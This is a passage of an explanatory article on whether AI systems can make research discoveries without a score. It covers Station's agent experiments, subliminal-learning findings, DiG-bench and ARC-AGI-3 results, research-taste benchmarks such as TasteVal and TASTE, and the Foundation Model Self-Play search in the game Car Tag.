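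Because Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, we can't tell which one mattered more. Even without either mechanism, Station's agents recovered about three times as much as the best competing system on this task. Most of the advantage therefore came from something else, perhaps the mixture of models or the way the agents shared their work, though Du and Chung do not credit any single feature.

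They also asked an author of the box-pushing paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with its findings. Three quarters got a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details that would reveal little about planning. One author's opinion is weak evidence, especially about rival approaches to the author's own subject, but this discouraging result is the study's most direct measure of whether the agents could think of good questions.

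### The question and the equipment

People had already done some of the hardest work by suspecting that an RL agent might be planning without being programmed to, and by seeing that this was worth investigating. Station's agents received that question along with a trained network in which researchers had already found plans. For the task about time, the agents had to train the networks themselves, and they recovered the least. With only three tasks, however, the difference could have other causes.

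Chung also co-wrote the box-pushing paper, so he knew which experiments would work. A task description can contain hints that its writer does not notice. But the other systems received the same description and recovered very little.

Some of the models may also have been trained on the paper, which came out in April 2025. Their training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026, depending on the model. Du and Chung reply that the models could not produce most of the findings when asked directly, and that Station's agents had to support each finding with experiments. The reply is reasonable, but partial recall of the paper could still help an agent choose the right experiment.

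Rediscovery tasks also give no credit for anything new. Du and Chung therefore set two more tasks with no target paper, ran each once, and looked through the results for interesting findings.

One task was about subliminal learning. If a language model that prefers cats writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too. Researchers often train the second model by adding a small set of adjustable weights, and a setting called the rank determines how many. The agents found that the preference carried over best at medium ranks. Nief and colleagues independently reported the same pattern in a paper that appeared after the agents' training data ended. Feng later showed that the pattern disappears with enough training data and a learning rate suited to each rank, which both the agents and Nief and colleagues had overlooked.

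The agents then found an effect that Du and Chung believe is new. At a high rank, training the whole second model left its preference for cats at about 4%, but training only its earlier layers raised the preference to 30%. Du and Chung saw the same effect with four other animals. They have not yet worked out how it depends on the learning rate.

The other task was about models that make mistakes when describing images. The agents found that halving the output of one component in a model's last two layers raised the model's score from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, so most of the original gain was probably luck. Three other models improved by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The effect seems to be real, but people had to run the larger test to measure it.

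These are modest discoveries of the kind researchers publish all the time. They are evidence that AI can discover things without a score, but weaker evidence that it can make discoveries anywhere, because people chose the topics and picked the best results from the reports.

### Games with hidden rules and hidden goals

Station's agents may have fallen short because they could not work out how unfamiliar things behave, or because they could not tell what was worth investigating. Two recent tests measure the first ability almost in isolation.

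*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 small games in which the player knows neither the rules nor the goal. The player sees a short string of text, chooses from a few actions and watches what changes. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games also have a creative mode for free experiments. In another game, a player who has learned to build a bridge comes to a barrier too wide for it, and can discover in creative mode that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long.

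Claude Opus 5 did best of the models that played all the games, winning 50 of the 70. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model, won one. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but this comparison favours people because it combines the best results of many volunteers, who tended to be puzzle enthusiasts. Combining the models' results in the same way gives 57 wins out of 70, and 9 out of 20 on the two hardest difficulty levels. Since the researchers ranked the games by how hard they were for machines, the low scores on the hardest ones partly follow from the ranking.

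The researchers also told Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of each game, without advice on strategy. It won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to find the rules itself, and it almost stopped using creative mode. So the difficulty was in discovering the rules, not in planning or keeping track of a long game.

In August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark guessed in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI would match people on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. The researchers' runs also ended in August, before the current generation of models appeared. Progress on a similar test suggests that AI may match people sooner than Clark guessed.

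That test is ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series based on Chollet's ideas. It also hides the rules and the goal, but it shows the player a grid of coloured squares instead of text. Soon after its release in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* then rise very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
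|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Some of the rise came from better use of the models' memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry only its own notes between steps, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to everyone and nobody developed them for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

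GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. The Atari agents, by contrast, practised for 900 hours and failed when the cars stopped moving. GPT-6 Astra had far more training before it saw these games, but it could use that training in games it had never played.

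Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the other. Prime Agent, a system built around Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but did no better than Opus 5 alone on the hardest games in DiG-bench. ARC-AGI-3 is also difficult partly because models have to interpret pictures. When Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of its games as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every level.

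In both tests, the player has to discover the goal, but the game always has one. Clearing a level confirms that the player was right, and nobody has to judge whether a discovery is interesting. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Choosing experiments and choosing projects

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The test supplies the problem and measures the other two skills. A model proposes experiments on one of eight tasks in AI research, a separate model codes and runs them, and the first model sees the scores before deciding what to try next. At least two human experts worked on each task under the same conditions.

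Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert attempts. It reached the same result with 2.3 times less computing on average, so it would take about 17 hours to get as far as an expert had in 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Each run also cost about a thirtieth as much.

Byrnes had argued that faster experiments would not be enough because someone has to choose informative ones. On these tasks, AI can now make such choices at least as well as experienced researchers. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results, so a bad choice soon led to a low score.

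The tasks included choosing training data, predicting human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. People had picked these problems and written the scoring programs, and the model only had to maximize the score.

Models do much worse when they have to choose between projects that nobody has carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which proposal experienced researchers had preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers had first discussed their disagreements, and the test includes only pairs on which they felt strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the researchers' choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

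That is only slightly better than guessing. A model that guessed at random on each of 92 pairs would do as well about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed, at least one would do as well about a third of the time.

One weakness of the test is that the experts may be wrong. Nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which was more useful, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the experts seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had done little reasoning and could not search the web.

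An earlier test, *TastyBench*, avoided expert opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did badly as well, but the developers suspected that citations were a poor measure of good research. To test judgement where there is no score, researchers have to invent one, and the result depends on how well that score measures judgement.

### A language model as the judge of novelty

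A system meant to keep making discoveries produces thousands of ideas, too many for a panel of experts to judge, so developers often use a language model to pick out the interesting ones. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) describes one such system that is simple enough to follow step by step.

They tested it on Car Tag, a game in which a pursuer chases an evader across an endless plane. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply. The language model GPT-4o writes short programs to steer both cars. If the pursuer catches the evader after n time steps, the evader scores n/1000 and the pursuer scores 1 − n/1000. If there is no catch within 1,000 steps, the evader gets 1 and the pursuer gets 0.

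The most ambitious version, called Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps an archive of programs for each side and repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a pursuer, an evader, the result of a match between them, and a few similar programs. It then writes a program that is supposed to be "interestingly new".
2. Another model turns the text of the program into a list of 64 numbers. Similar programs get similar lists, so the system can find the new program's nearest neighbours in the archive.
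3. GPT-4o compares the new program with these neighbours and decides whether it is really different.
4. If it is different, the system adds it to the archive, however well or badly it plays. If not, it replaces its nearest neighbour only if it plays better.

Because of the last step, an unusual idea competes only with similar ideas, so a clumsy first version can survive long enough to improve, even if a more familiar kind of program would easily beat it. Novelty search protects stepping stones similarly, but Lehman and Stanley had to choose its measure of difference themselves. Here GPT-4o's output determines what counts as different, and it can reflect differences that nobody listed in advance.

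The researchers compared this with three simpler versions. Each wrote 250 programs per side:

| Version | What guides the search | Result in Car Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | The previous program only | Good pursuers, weak evaders, less variety |
| Vanilla self-play | The previous program and how well it did | Good pursuers and evaders, less variety |
| Novelty search | Being different from earlier programs | Great variety, weak evaders |
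| Quality-diversity | Being different, or beating a similar program | Good pursuers and evaders, great variety |

The programs used a wide range of methods, including tree search, simulated evolution and formulas for predicting the opponent's path. Some evaders avoided imaginary obstacles. The quality-diversity version's best pursuers were at least as good as two human-designed ones, and its best evader matched a human-designed one. But when the best programs from each version played one another, the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance.

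Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned a lot about pursuit from textbooks and published code. This would explain how it could write good pursuers without being given any results. It is therefore hard to say what the search added for pursuers. The search seems to have mattered more for evaders, since the open-loop version had trouble with them.

The measure of variety also favours the methods that seek novelty, because the researchers calculated it from the same kind of lists of numbers that those methods use to organise their archives. The lists describe a program's text, not how the car moves. But some of the cars did move in very different ways.

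GPT-4o's judgement replaced only part of the missing score, because it was used to judge whether a strategy was new, while the result of the chase showed whether it was good. Novelty search, which did not use that result, produced many strategies but few good evaders. In a field without a winner, a language model would have to judge both novelty and quality. Station relies on language models in much this way, for its automated reviews and for Meta Reflection. The low ratings from the paper's author suggest that the questions these models select as interesting still differ a good deal from those a researcher would choose.

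### What these systems owe to the game-playing programs

Foundation Model Self-Play borrows most directly from games. As in AlphaGo Zero, each side has to improve because its opponent does. But GPT-4o's weights never change during the search, so the search has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's training step. A few of the programs GPT-4o wrote use RL to steer their cars. The archive comes from research on simulated evolution, and the ideas come largely from human writing.

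Station borrows even less from game-playing systems. Its agents' networks don't learn during a run either, and the agents receive no reward signal to measure how well they are doing. They improve by keeping notes and reading one another's papers, as scientists do. AI Scientist-v2, which explores a tree of experiments, is more like AlphaGo, but it recovered far fewer findings. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute this to the tree search. Still, AlphaGo's search relied on value estimates corrected using the results of real games, and an open research question has no such results.

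Games may have contributed more through the language models' earlier training. Battleday and colleagues speculate that models do well on DiG-bench because developers now train them with RL in a vast number of environments, so a short new game resembles things they have already practised. If so, the models' results on ARC-AGI-3 are probably a success for RL too, and the training would be a larger version of AdA's practice on many simulated tasks. Developers have not published enough about their training to confirm this.

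It is less clear how such practice could teach a model which research projects are worth doing, because no program can score that choice and supply a reward. On TASTE, at least, the best model still fell well short of the experts.
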